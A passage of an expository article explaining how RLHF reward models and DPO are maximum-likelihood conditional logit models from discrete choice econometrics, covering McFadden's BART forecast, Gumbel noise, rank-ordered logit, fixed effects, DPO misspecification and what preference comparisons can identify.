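# Discrete Choice Econometrics and AI Reward Models

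## Two traditions of learning what people value from their choices

Discrete choice analysis is a branch of econometrics that infers what people value from their choices among a limited set of options, such as driving to work or taking the bus. Economists have used it since the 1970s to forecast demand for new services and to put a money value on things that have no price, like a shorter commute. A reward model, a newer tool from machine learning, is a neural network that gives a single score to an answer a chatbot might write. Engineers fit it to records of people choosing between answers. Both methods use people's choices to estimate numbers that represent how much they value the options.

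The two traditions also share a formula. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1) of the difference between their scores. This is the two-option case of the conditional logit, the choice model for which the economist Daniel McFadden is known. Econometricians have spent fifty years studying what this formula can reveal about people and where it misleads. Much of what they found should apply to reward models, provided that people comparing chatbot answers behave enough like commuters choosing a train.

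### How engineers train a reward model

Engineers build reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An influential early version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), used simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, usually in three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to train behaviours such as a backflip, for which a scoring rule is hard to write by hand.

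OpenAI used the same idea to turn GPT-3, which merely continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in three steps. First, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, using some 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 on them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36.

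To make the reward model, the team took the language model from the first step, removed its final layer, and had the network output one number instead of a next word. Call that number $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\text{average of } \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the one the annotator rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. The loss is small when the network assigns high probability to the choices annotators made.

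In the third step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the trained model $\pi$ moves away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL coefficient $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model can start producing odd texts that score well only because the reward model was never trained on anything like them.

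Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the need for a separate reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the trained model: $r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, so engineers can fit the language model directly to the comparisons. This method, DPO, still uses the Bradley–Terry choice model.

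RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and describes its role as training for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Companies collect feedback in many forms, from eight-point scales to thumbs up or down, but according to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone still trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to one chosen and one rejected answer for the Bradley–Terry loss.

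The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high for such a complex task, and it probably is, but two annotators still disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons. The disagreement could come from carelessness, close calls, or real differences in taste. The function $r(x,y)$ doesn't depend on the annotator, so the fitted model treats all of these as the same thing.

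### What a discrete choice analyst does

An econometrician studying commuters starts with much the same kind of record. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper for that year's economics prize, lists the analyst's data: some attributes of each person (such as age and income), the options open to that person, and the option the person took. The data do not include utility, the economist's word for how much a person values something.

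A random utility model fills the gap with an assumption. Person $n$ gets from option $j$ the utility

$$U_{nj} = V_{nj} + \varepsilon_{nj}$$

and picks the option with the highest total. $V_{nj}$ is the systematic part, which the analyst builds from things in the data. For a commuter it might be $\beta_{\text{time}} \times \text{minutes} + \beta_{\text{cost}} \times \text{dollars}$, where the taste coefficients $\beta$ are the weights the person puts on each feature. Everything else goes into $\varepsilon_{nj}$: the heavy bag, the broken heater on the number 12 bus, a dislike of crowds. Since the analyst cannot see $\varepsilon$, the best she can do is state a probability that option $i$ wins:

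$$P_{ni} = \Pr\big(V_{ni} + \varepsilon_{ni} > V_{nj} + \varepsilon_{nj} \text{ for every other } j\big)$$

To calculate a probability from this, she must assume a distribution for $\varepsilon$. Normally distributed noise gives the probit model. The extreme value distribution, another bell-like curve, gives the conditional logit, in which each option's probability is proportional to $e^{V}$.

Researchers disagree about what the noise represents. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, psychologists treated choice itself as random, so the same person facing the same options might choose differently tomorrow. McFadden treated the person as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's ignorance. Both interpretations give the same formula, but they explain an annotator who disagrees with the majority differently. She may have wavered, as the psychologists' view suggests,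 or her choice may reflect some unrecorded feature of her or the answers, as McFadden's view implies. Christiano and colleagues added a third kind of noise in their work with video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is far better, a case where a purely logistic model predicts almost no errors.

The coefficients are estimated by maximum likelihood. For any trial values of $\beta$, the model assigns a probability to each choice in the data. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, the probability of the entire record, and the estimate is the $\beta$ that makes it largest. For example, suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 pick A. If $d$ is the difference in utility, the likelihood is $\sigma(d)^{73}(1-\sigma(d))^{27}$, which peaks where $\sigma(d) = 0.73$, at a difference of about 1. With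 thousands of choices among options that differ in many features, a computer has to search for the peak.

Engineers train a reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of this likelihood, averaged over comparisons, as Rafailov and colleagues note. Training a reward model is therefore maximum likelihood estimation of a choice model, with a neural network in place of the economist's weighted sum.

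The two traditions use their fitted models differently. An economist who has the coefficients can change a feature, or add an option that does not exist yet, and recompute everyone's choice probabilities to forecast demand. She can also calculate how much money a feature is worth to people. If a minute of travel lowers utility by 0.05 and a dollar of fare lowers it by 0.25, then commuters would pay 20 cents to save a minute, or $12 to save an hour, and a transport agency can compare that with the cost of a faster line. A reward model has billions of weights, none of which means anything on its own. Engineers use the model's output as a target for training the language model.

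Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes economics as a culture of inference and reinforcement learning as a culture of control. Economists focus on recovering preferences and constraints from data, and the best course of action follows from these. Control engineers usually take the objective as given and work on how to achieve it. RLHF does not fit this division well because, like econometricians, its engineers must estimate something from human choices, in their case the objective, before they can optimise anything. They also face what Rawat calls the defining challenge of econometrics, which is whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would have produced the same observations. Economists say that a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely.

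The two traditions also differ in their data. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, distinguish revealed preference, which comes from real choices, from stated preference, which comes from choices under experimental conditions. A commuter who takes the train has paid for the ticket and makes the trip, whereas an annotator paid to say which answer is better bears no consequences from the choice and usually did not write the prompt. Most reward-model data is therefore closer to survey data. Economists have long worked with such surveys, so their tools still apply, but inferring what people would want for themselves from what they pick in an exercise needs a separate argument.

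### From Thurstone to a railway forecast

The origins of the shared formula predate both fields. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of a thing varies from one moment to the next, so people sometimes misorder two similar things, and do so more often the closer the two are. If the impressions are normally distributed, this is the probit model for two options. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their logistic version in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce derived the form for many options from the axiom that the odds of choosing A over B should not depend on what else is on offer. A year later the economist Jacob Marschak brought this work into economics by recasting it in terms of people maximising utility.

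McFadden's contribution began with a student's thesis on where to place freeways. A freeway must follow one route or another, and the economics of the time had few tools for analyzing choices between distinct options. According to Henderson's short Econlib biography, McFadden did not finish solving the student's problem until 1968, well after she had finished the thesis. He then presented the general method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972), a working paper that came out in print in 1974.

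Bradley and Terry's basic method estimates a separate score for each item from that item's wins and losses, so it cannot score an item that no one has compared. McFadden made utility a function of the option's features, so an analyst can compute a utility for a new option by describing it. Reward models work this way too. The network computes a score from the text of an answer, so it can score answers that no annotator ever saw. In this respect, reward models are closer to McFadden's conditional logit than to Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, even though they are called Bradley-Terry models.

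McFadden tested this on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway under construction around San Francisco in the early 1970s. Planners then relied mostly on gravity models, which predict traffic between two zones from their size and the travel time between them, and which are of little use for predicting demand for a new kind of transport. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002), McFadden recounts how the team surveyed commuters in 1972 and a larger group in 1973, forecast how they would travel once the trains ran, and interviewed the same people again in 1975.

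| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 points too low |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 points too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 points too high |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 points too high |

Official forecasters predicted that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. BART's own forecast of total ridership for 1975 was too high by a similar factor, at 258,500 riders compared with an actual 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine.

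People usually quote only the last row of the table, which makes the model look more accurate than it was. The forecast for buses was too high by more than a fifth, and the forecast for driving alone was too low by four percentage points. McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. Still, all four shares were roughly right even though no respondent had ever ridden the city's new railway, while the official method was off by more than a factor of two.

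The reward model in RLHF has a similar task. Annotators compare answers from one version of the language model, training then changes that version, and the reward model has to score the new version's answers. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the cycle, which is similar to going back to the same commuters in 1975. In practice, most of their comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

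### Whom the RLHF papers cite

None of the three papers that did most to shape the practice cites McFadden, which suggests that machine learning has neglected this literature. Christiano and colleagues credit their choice model to Bradley and Terry, to a choice rule from the psychologists Luce and Roger Shepard, and to the Elo ratings used to rank chess players. Ouyang and colleagues take their loss function from an earlier OpenAI paper on summarising text, and cite neither Bradley and Terry nor Luce. Rafailov and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry, Luce, and the statistician Robin Plackett, who extended the model to rankings.

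Lambert's lecture is perhaps the more telling case, because it is about the origins of "preferences" in economics and philosophy. It covers work from a 1662 logic textbook through Bentham and von Neumann to Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, but omits discrete choice analysis.

Researchers in other parts of the field know the connection well. Its oldest form concerns behaviour over time. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, helped launch inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward function from what an agent does. Economists had been estimating models of this type, which they call dynamic discrete choice models, since at least John Rust's work in 1987, and O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connects the algorithms of the two fields. For single choices, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices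 with Gaussian Processes* (2024) cites McFadden as the source of random utility models. Rawat's survey includes a section on structural identification in its chapter on RLHF.

Stanford explicitly teaches the link between discrete choice and reward models. In lecture slides, Koyejo equates "utility" in choice models with "reward" in reinforcement learning and uses the BART forecast as an example. The slides misattribute McFadden's conditional logit paper to Luce and date it 1959. A Stanford course scheduled for autumn 2026 covers random utility, logit and probit about three weeks before RLHF and DPO (Stanford, 2026). *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a Stanford textbook, names McFadden's discrete choice econometrics among its foundations in its *Conclusion*, and warns that the model's assumptions fail when people's preferences differ.

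So "neglected" is fair for the papers that set the standard recipe but too strong for the field as a whole. A missing citation isn't much of a fault in itself, either. Bradley and Terry are the right people to credit for a formula with two options, and machine learning researchers worked out some of its consequences without help from economists. For example, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards because comparisons don't determine the zero point. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding any function of the prompt to a reward changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

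InstructGPT provides a small example of the problems caused by this separation. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairwise comparisons into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They traced this to the strong correlation among comparisons from the same ranking, and fixed it by processing each prompt's comparisons together. Econometricians had had a model for such data since around 1980, the rank-ordered logit, which treats a ranking of nine answers as eight successive choices: the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. Counting the ranking as 36 separate comparisons overstates how much the annotator has revealed. If the rank-ordered logit is correct, both approaches estimate the same underlying scores, so the harm here was slight and the engineers' fix was sensible. The problem would have mattered more to an economist, who reports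 how uncertain her estimates are, because wrongly treating the 36 comparisons as independent would make those estimates look too precise.

The drawbacks are probably greater when researchers need to interpret the scores. Ouyang and colleagues consider the question of whom their models are aligned to extremely important, yet their loss function pools every annotator's comparisons as if they came from one person. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) had noted that researchers could use, or misuse, the logit without reference to a theory of choice. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's reward model this way, using a loss function that had worked for summaries.

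## Why a Bradley–Terry reward model is a conditional logit

If the noise in a random utility model has a Gumbel distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula follows in a few lines of algebra. With slightly more algebra, the same derivation extends to choices among many answers and to full rankings. The training loss of a reward model is then the negative of McFadden's log-likelihood.

### The noise behind the formula

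The Gumbel distribution is the extreme value distribution of the previous section under its other name. Its curve looks like a bell with a longer tail on the right, and a Gumbel variable falls below $t$ with probability

$$\Pr(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$$

Suppose an annotator gets utility $V_A + \varepsilon_A$ from answer A and $V_B + \varepsilon_B$ from answer B, with independent Gumbel noise in each. Let $d = V_A - V_B$, and hold $\varepsilon_A$ fixed at some value $t$ for a moment. She then prefers A whenever $\varepsilon_B$ is below $d + t$, which happens with probability $\exp(-e^{-(d+t)})$. Since $t$ varies, we average this over all its possible values, weighting each by the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$:

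$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp(-e^{-(d+t)})\, e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})\,dt$$

The substitution $u = e^{-t}$ makes the integral easy:

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-d})}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(d)$$

The difference of two independent Gumbel variables with the same scale has a logistic distribution. If the utility of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$ plus independent standard Gumbel noise, then the probability of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in their $r$ values, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

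Modelers assume Gumbel noise mostly because it is easy to compute with. Dagsvik (2000) writes in *Probabilistic Models for Qualitative Choice Behavior* that the logit and the probit give almost indistinguishable results in most applications with two options. With more options, the probit requires an integral with no simple solution. In 1976 McFadden judged it elementary to evaluate for three options, computationally demanding for four or five, and impractical for more. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) described the conditional logit as the most widely used method for choices among several options, and as extremely attractive for its computational simplicity. They proposed a replacement because the assumption of independent noise is unrealistic when some options resemble each other.

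The shape of the noise matters more when one answer is much better than the other. Dagsvik also gives a model with much heavier tails, based on the Cauchy distribution, in which $P(A \succ B) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan(d)$. At a utility difference of $d = 1$, the two models nearly agree: annotators choose the better answer 75% of the time under the Cauchy model and 73% under the logit. At $d = 5$, they choose the worse answer 6% of the time under the Cauchy model, against 0.7% under the logit. Christiano and colleagues allow for such mistakes in another way, by assuming that annotators respond at random 10% of the time.

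### Three answers, and rankings

With more than two answers, A has to beat every rival. The probabilities of beating each one multiply together inside the integral, and the same substitution gives the conditional logit:

$$P_j = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

Suppose answers A, B and C have scores 1.2, 0.4 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 3.32, 1.49 and 1, which sum to 5.81. If an annotator sees all three answers, she picks A with probability 3.32/5.81, or 0.57, B with probability 0.26 and C with probability 0.17. If she sees only A and B, she picks A with probability 3.32/(3.32 + 1.49), or 0.69, which equals $\sigma(1.2 - 0.4)$.

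But comparisons of two answers can't confirm the three-answer formula. Dagsvik credits John Yellott with a proof, published in 1977, that independent and identically distributed noise gives this formula for three or more options only if it is Gumbel. Other distributions can also give the formula for pairs. If the Gumbel curve is flipped so that its long tail points to the left, A still beats B 69% of the time, since the difference of two flipped Gumbels is also logistic. But the chances among all three become 0.61, 0.25 and 0.14. Someone who fits a reward model to pairs and then uses it to predict which of three answers people would choose is therefore relying on an untested assumption about the noise.

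The formula extends to rankings through the rank-ordered logit, which economists also call the exploded logit and machine learning researchers call the Plackett–Luce model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write it for $K$ answers, numbered from best to worst, as

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{V_j}}$$

In the example, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.57 × 0.60 = 0.34, where 0.60 is the probability that B is chosen over C after A is removed. The probabilities of the three rankings that place A above B again sum to 0.69, so the model for rankings is consistent with the model for pairs.

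InstructGPT's loss treats the pairs within a ranking as separate comparisons, but three independent comparisons can form a cycle. In the example, the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.69 × 0.60 × 0.23, or 9.6%. The cycle in the other direction has the same probability, an equality that Dagsvik derives from Luce's axiom. The pairwise likelihood therefore wrongly assigns 19% of its probability to outcomes that no ranking can produce.

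### The same likelihood in two notations

For $N$ people choosing among $J$ options, McFadden wrote the log-likelihood as

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} S_{jn}\log P_{jn}, \qquad P_{jn} = \frac{e^{\beta' z_{jn}}}{\sum_{i} e^{\beta' z_{in}}}$$

Here $S_{jn}$ is 1 if person $n$ chose option $j$ and 0 otherwise, $z_{jn}$ lists the features of the option, and $\beta' z_{jn}$ is its utility, a weighted sum of those features. Now set $J = 2$. Only the chosen option contributes to the sum, so each comparison adds the logarithm of the winner's probability. If we write $r(x,y)$ instead of $\beta' z$, we get

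$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_n,y_{w,n}) - r(x_n,y_{l,n})\big) = -N \times \text{loss}$$

where the loss is the one that Ouyang and colleagues used to train InstructGPT's reward model. When an annotator prefers A to B in the example, the loss on that comparison is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. When she prefers B, it is 1.17.

The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) introduces reward learning through the discrete choice literature. It treats the prompt as the situation a decision maker faces and the possible answers as her options.

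Econometricians also know what the maximum looks like. Setting the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{n}\sum_{j}(S_{jn} - P_{jn})\,z_{jn} = 0$$

This first-order condition requires each feature's total over the chosen answers to equal the total the model predicts. Suppose one feature is whether an answer contains a bulleted list, and in 1,000 comparisons exactly one of the two answers has a list. If the answer with the list won 620 times, the fitted model's probabilities for the answers with lists must sum to 620. If lists were the only feature, their coefficient would be log(620/380), or 0.49. With more features the coefficient would change, but the predicted total would still be 620.

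The condition applies to reward models almost unchanged. The last step of a typical reward model is a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers that the network computes from the text. Those numbers correspond to $z$ and the weights to $\beta$, so a reward model is a conditional logit on features that the network learns. At a minimum of the loss, the condition holds for each feature. Engineers often stop training early to avoid overfitting, and then it holds only roughly.

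Lists may have won because annotators like them, or because answers with lists were more thorough in ways that no other feature captured. The condition does not distinguish between these explanations, and the fitted coefficient raises the reward for lists in both cases.

### Another conditional logit

Econometrics has a second method called conditional logit, and statistical software adds to the confusion. The manual for the statistics package Stata describes a conditional logistic regression command that handles matched medical data and "fixed-effects logit". According to Stata's guide to *Models for discrete choices*, McFadden's model also uses conditional logistic regression.

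The fixed-effects version comes from Chamberlain (1979), in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data*, although D'Haultfoeuille and Iaria (2019) trace the idea back to the statistician Georg Rasch in 1961. Chamberlain studied repeated observations of the same person or family, each with its own unknown constant. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback has the same structure, because some annotators are lenient and approve of nearly everything. Let annotator $n$ approve of answer $j$ with probability $\sigma(a_n + V_j)$, where $a_n$ is her leniency. If each annotator rates only a few answers, estimating every $a_n$ along with the utilities $V_j$ gives the wrong utilities, even with an unlimited number of annotators.

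Chamberlain's solution is to condition on how many times each person said yes. Take an annotator who approved of exactly one of two answers. The probability that it was A is

$$\frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}}$$

and her leniency has cancelled. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, which explains why, as Chamberlain points out, a standard conditional logit program can do the estimation. But "conditional" means different things in the two methods. McFadden's probabilities are conditional on the options available, while Chamberlain's are conditional on the number of positive responses.

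The connection also shows one benefit of asking annotators to compare answers instead of rating them. An annotator's leniency adds the same constant to both answers, so it cancels in the comparison. Differences in taste remain, since the values of $V$ for an annotator who likes short answers and one who likes long ones differ by more than a constant.

### DPO as a choice model

The logit appears a second time in RLHF, in the language model that comes out of training. If training could solve the penalised problem exactly, the trained model would write answer $y$ with probability

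$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}}$$

Zeng and colleagues identify this as a perturbed utility model from choice theory, in which a decision maker maximises expected reward minus a penalty. In RLHF the penalty is for departing from the starting model. The trained model is also a conditional logit over every possible text, with utility $r/\lambda + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the starting model wrote the three example answers equally often and $\lambda$ were 1, the trained model would write them 57%, 26% and 17% of the time.

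DPO runs this formula backwards, as the previous section described. It takes $\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ as the utility of an answer, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the language model, and maximises the same log-likelihood:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_n \log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,n}|x_n)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,n}|x_n)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,n}|x_n)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,n}|x_n)}\right)$$

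So DPO is a conditional logit with an unusual utility function. Small differences in utility can require large changes in the language model. With $\lambda = 0.1$, fitting the utility difference of 0.8 between A and B means raising the odds of writing A instead of B by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000.

The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. A real language model can't do this, because it has far fewer weights than there are pairs of prompts and answers. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out the consequences. Let $r^*$ be the true utility function and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of utility functions that the language model can express. With unlimited data, DPO finds

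$$\arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{\text{pair}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{\text{pair}} \,\|\, p^{r}_{\text{pair}}\big)$$

where $n_{\text{pair}}$ counts how often annotators compared a given pair, and $p^*$ and $p^r$ are the true and fitted choice probabilities. If $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{R}$, the minimum is zero and DPO recovers the right answer whatever the counts. Otherwise it settles for the closest approximation, and the counts determine what "closest" means.

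Their example has one prompt and three answers, with true utilities of 2 (best), 1 (middle) and 0 (worst). The language model has a single adjustable number $\theta$. It writes the middle answer with probability proportional to $e^{\theta}$, the best with $e^{-\theta}$ and the worst with 1, so it can't favour both the best and the middle answers over the worst. Training starts at $\theta = 0$. If nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and the worst answers, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them, which makes the best answer less likely. With $\lambda = 10$, the result depends on the comparisons as follows:

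| Answer | True utility | Before training | Mostly middle vs worst | Mostly best vs middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 33.3% | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| Middle | 1 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 31.7% |
| Worst | 0 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Average utility of the output | | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

People have the same tastes in both columns, every comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and data is plentiful. Yet one set of questions makes the language model worse than before training. RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise the average to about 1.02 in either case.

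Maximum likelihood usually behaves this way when the model is wrong. The choice of which pairs to compare then affects what the estimates converge to, whereas in a correct model it affects only their precision. A separate reward model that can't represent people's utilities will make the same kind of compromise as DPO. Its advantage is that its scores don't also have to serve as the probabilities of a text generator. Gopalan and colleagues make the generous assumption that it learns the true utilities.

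Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the utility of each answer in the training data. A penalty steers these numbers towards values that don't change the solution RLHF would reach, so they can absorb the part of the true utility that the language model can't represent. The team tested the method on three language models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, and it beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training setup. For example, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

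That is a large gain, but it may not all come from fixing the misspecification. The theory holds for large values of $\lambda$, which keep the language model close to its starting point, and an extra number per answer could also absorb errors in the labels.

### Where the two models differ in practice

Replacing a few named attributes with a neural network is a smaller change than it seems. In 1976 McFadden already allowed features to be complicated functions of the data, and noted that with enough of them $\beta' z$ can approximate any smooth utility function. With fixed features, the log-likelihood is strictly concave, so any competent optimizer will find its single peak. But a neural network's log-likelihood is not concave, and two training runs can reach different solutions.

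Reward models also have far fewer comparisons per item. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts them with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots using visitors' votes. Chatbot Arena used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate scores for 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, with each chatbot appearing in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, annotators typically see each answer once, so $N$ answers come with only $N/2$ comparisons. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each answer, which takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as $N \log N$. A reward model can therefore estimate an answer's score only from its resemblance to other answers. The paper proves that a neural network fitted this way converges on the true choice probabilities, provided that utility varies smoothly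 with the numerical representation of the text.

Annotators usually have to pick one of the two answers, whereas a commuter can stay at home. Economists model opting out as one more option. Suppose option C in the running example is "neither", with a utility of 0. Then 17% of annotators would choose it. If the utilities of A and B each fell by 3, to –1.8 and –2.6, that share would rise to 81%. A would still win 69% of forced comparisons with B, so those comparisons don't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

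People may also decline to choose because the answers are too different to compare. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DPO Unchained* that the Bradley–Terry model rules this out, since its two probabilities always sum to one. They build a more general theory of choice that allows incomparable pairs, and prove that a wide family of DPO-like training methods is compatible with it. So far they have tested it only in a toy experiment.

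The most important difference is probably in how the model is used after estimation. A transport agency uses its model to forecast demand for a handful of plans. RLHF searches an enormous space of texts for those with the highest estimated utility, which favours texts whose scores are too high by mistake. If a reward model scores 500 answers of identical quality, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the top score will be too high by about 1.5 on average. DPO drops the separate reward model, but this doesn't obviously help. Rafailov and colleagues left open how this over-optimisation shows up in DPO, and wondered whether it explained a slight decline in performance in one of their experiments.

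### Are the probabilities necessary?

A reward model used only to find good answers may not need to predict choice probabilities. Sun and colleagues argue that it only has to rank answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true utility would do, and the Bradley–Terry model is one option among several. A similar but older method in econometrics is Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, which McFadden described in 1976. It picks the coefficients that correctly predict the most choices. It doesn't require a particular noise distribution, but it uses the data less efficiently.

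Sun and colleagues propose using an ordinary classifier instead. They split each comparison into two examples, the winner labeled "won" and the loser labeled "lost", and train the classifier to predict the label from a single answer. In effect, it estimates an answer's chance of beating a typical rival. For a given prompt, this chance rises with the answer's utility, so ranking answers by it puts them in the correct order. The practical advantage is that engineers can use any off-the-shelf classifier.

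In more than 12,000 runs, they compared Bradley–Terry reward models with two alternatives, a neural network classifier and LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. The runs covered six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning) and two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators. To test each new reward model, they used it to select the best of 500 answers to a prompt, then scored that answer with the existing reward model.

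The classifiers generally did better at every quantity of data, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. But the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that. If every disagreement among InstructGPT's annotators came from independent mistakes at a constant rate, each annotator would be wrong about 16% of the time.

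This experiment can't show that the Bradley–Terry model describes people badly, because its simulated annotators followed that model. They chose the better answer with a probability given by the logistic function of a multiple of the difference in scores. The classifiers did better even though the Bradley–Terry model was correct for these data, so their advantage must lie in how well the methods learn from limited, noisy data. Real annotators could shift the comparison in either direction.

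The test also suits the argument because picking the best of 500 answers depends only on their order. Reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so the sizes of the scores matter too. With the earlier scores of 1.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, a language model that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.6, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by always writing B. If B's score rises to 0.8, the order is unchanged, but always writing B is now better.

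Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotators compare answers to different prompts, which improved the reward models substantially. The gain was greatest when the two answers to a single prompt were of similar quality, as randomly drawn answers tend to be, though their theory recommends comparing answers with similar rewards because lopsided comparisons reveal little about the size of the gap. Both the result and the recommendation are consistent with the conditional logit, in which the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the square of the difference in features, where $p$ is the probability that A wins. The information is zero when the outcome is certain, and also when the answers are identical. With a single feature, a comparison is most informative when the better answer wins about 92% of the time.

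A reward model can score a soup recipe and an explanation of tax law on the same scale, but an annotator asked which is the better answer may have no stable basis for choosing. Her interest in the questions would also affect her choice, whereas it cancels out when both answers respond to the same prompt.

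## What comparisons pin down when everyone shares the same tastes

Suppose all annotators have the same tastes, choose exactly as the conditional logit predicts, and can supply unlimited comparisons. A reward model fitted to their choices still would not fully recover their utility. The comparisons don't determine the unit of the scores or the zero point for each prompt. If the model doesn't measure something annotators care about, the estimated effect of whatever tends to accompany it, such as answer length, will include the effect of the missing factor.

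### Every prompt has its own zero

Suppose a reward model gives two soup recipes scores of 2 and 1, and two explanations of a tax rule scores of 1 and 0. In both cases it predicts that 73% of annotators prefer the better answer. Now add 100 to both tax scores. The predictions stay the same, because whatever we add to all answers to a prompt cancels:

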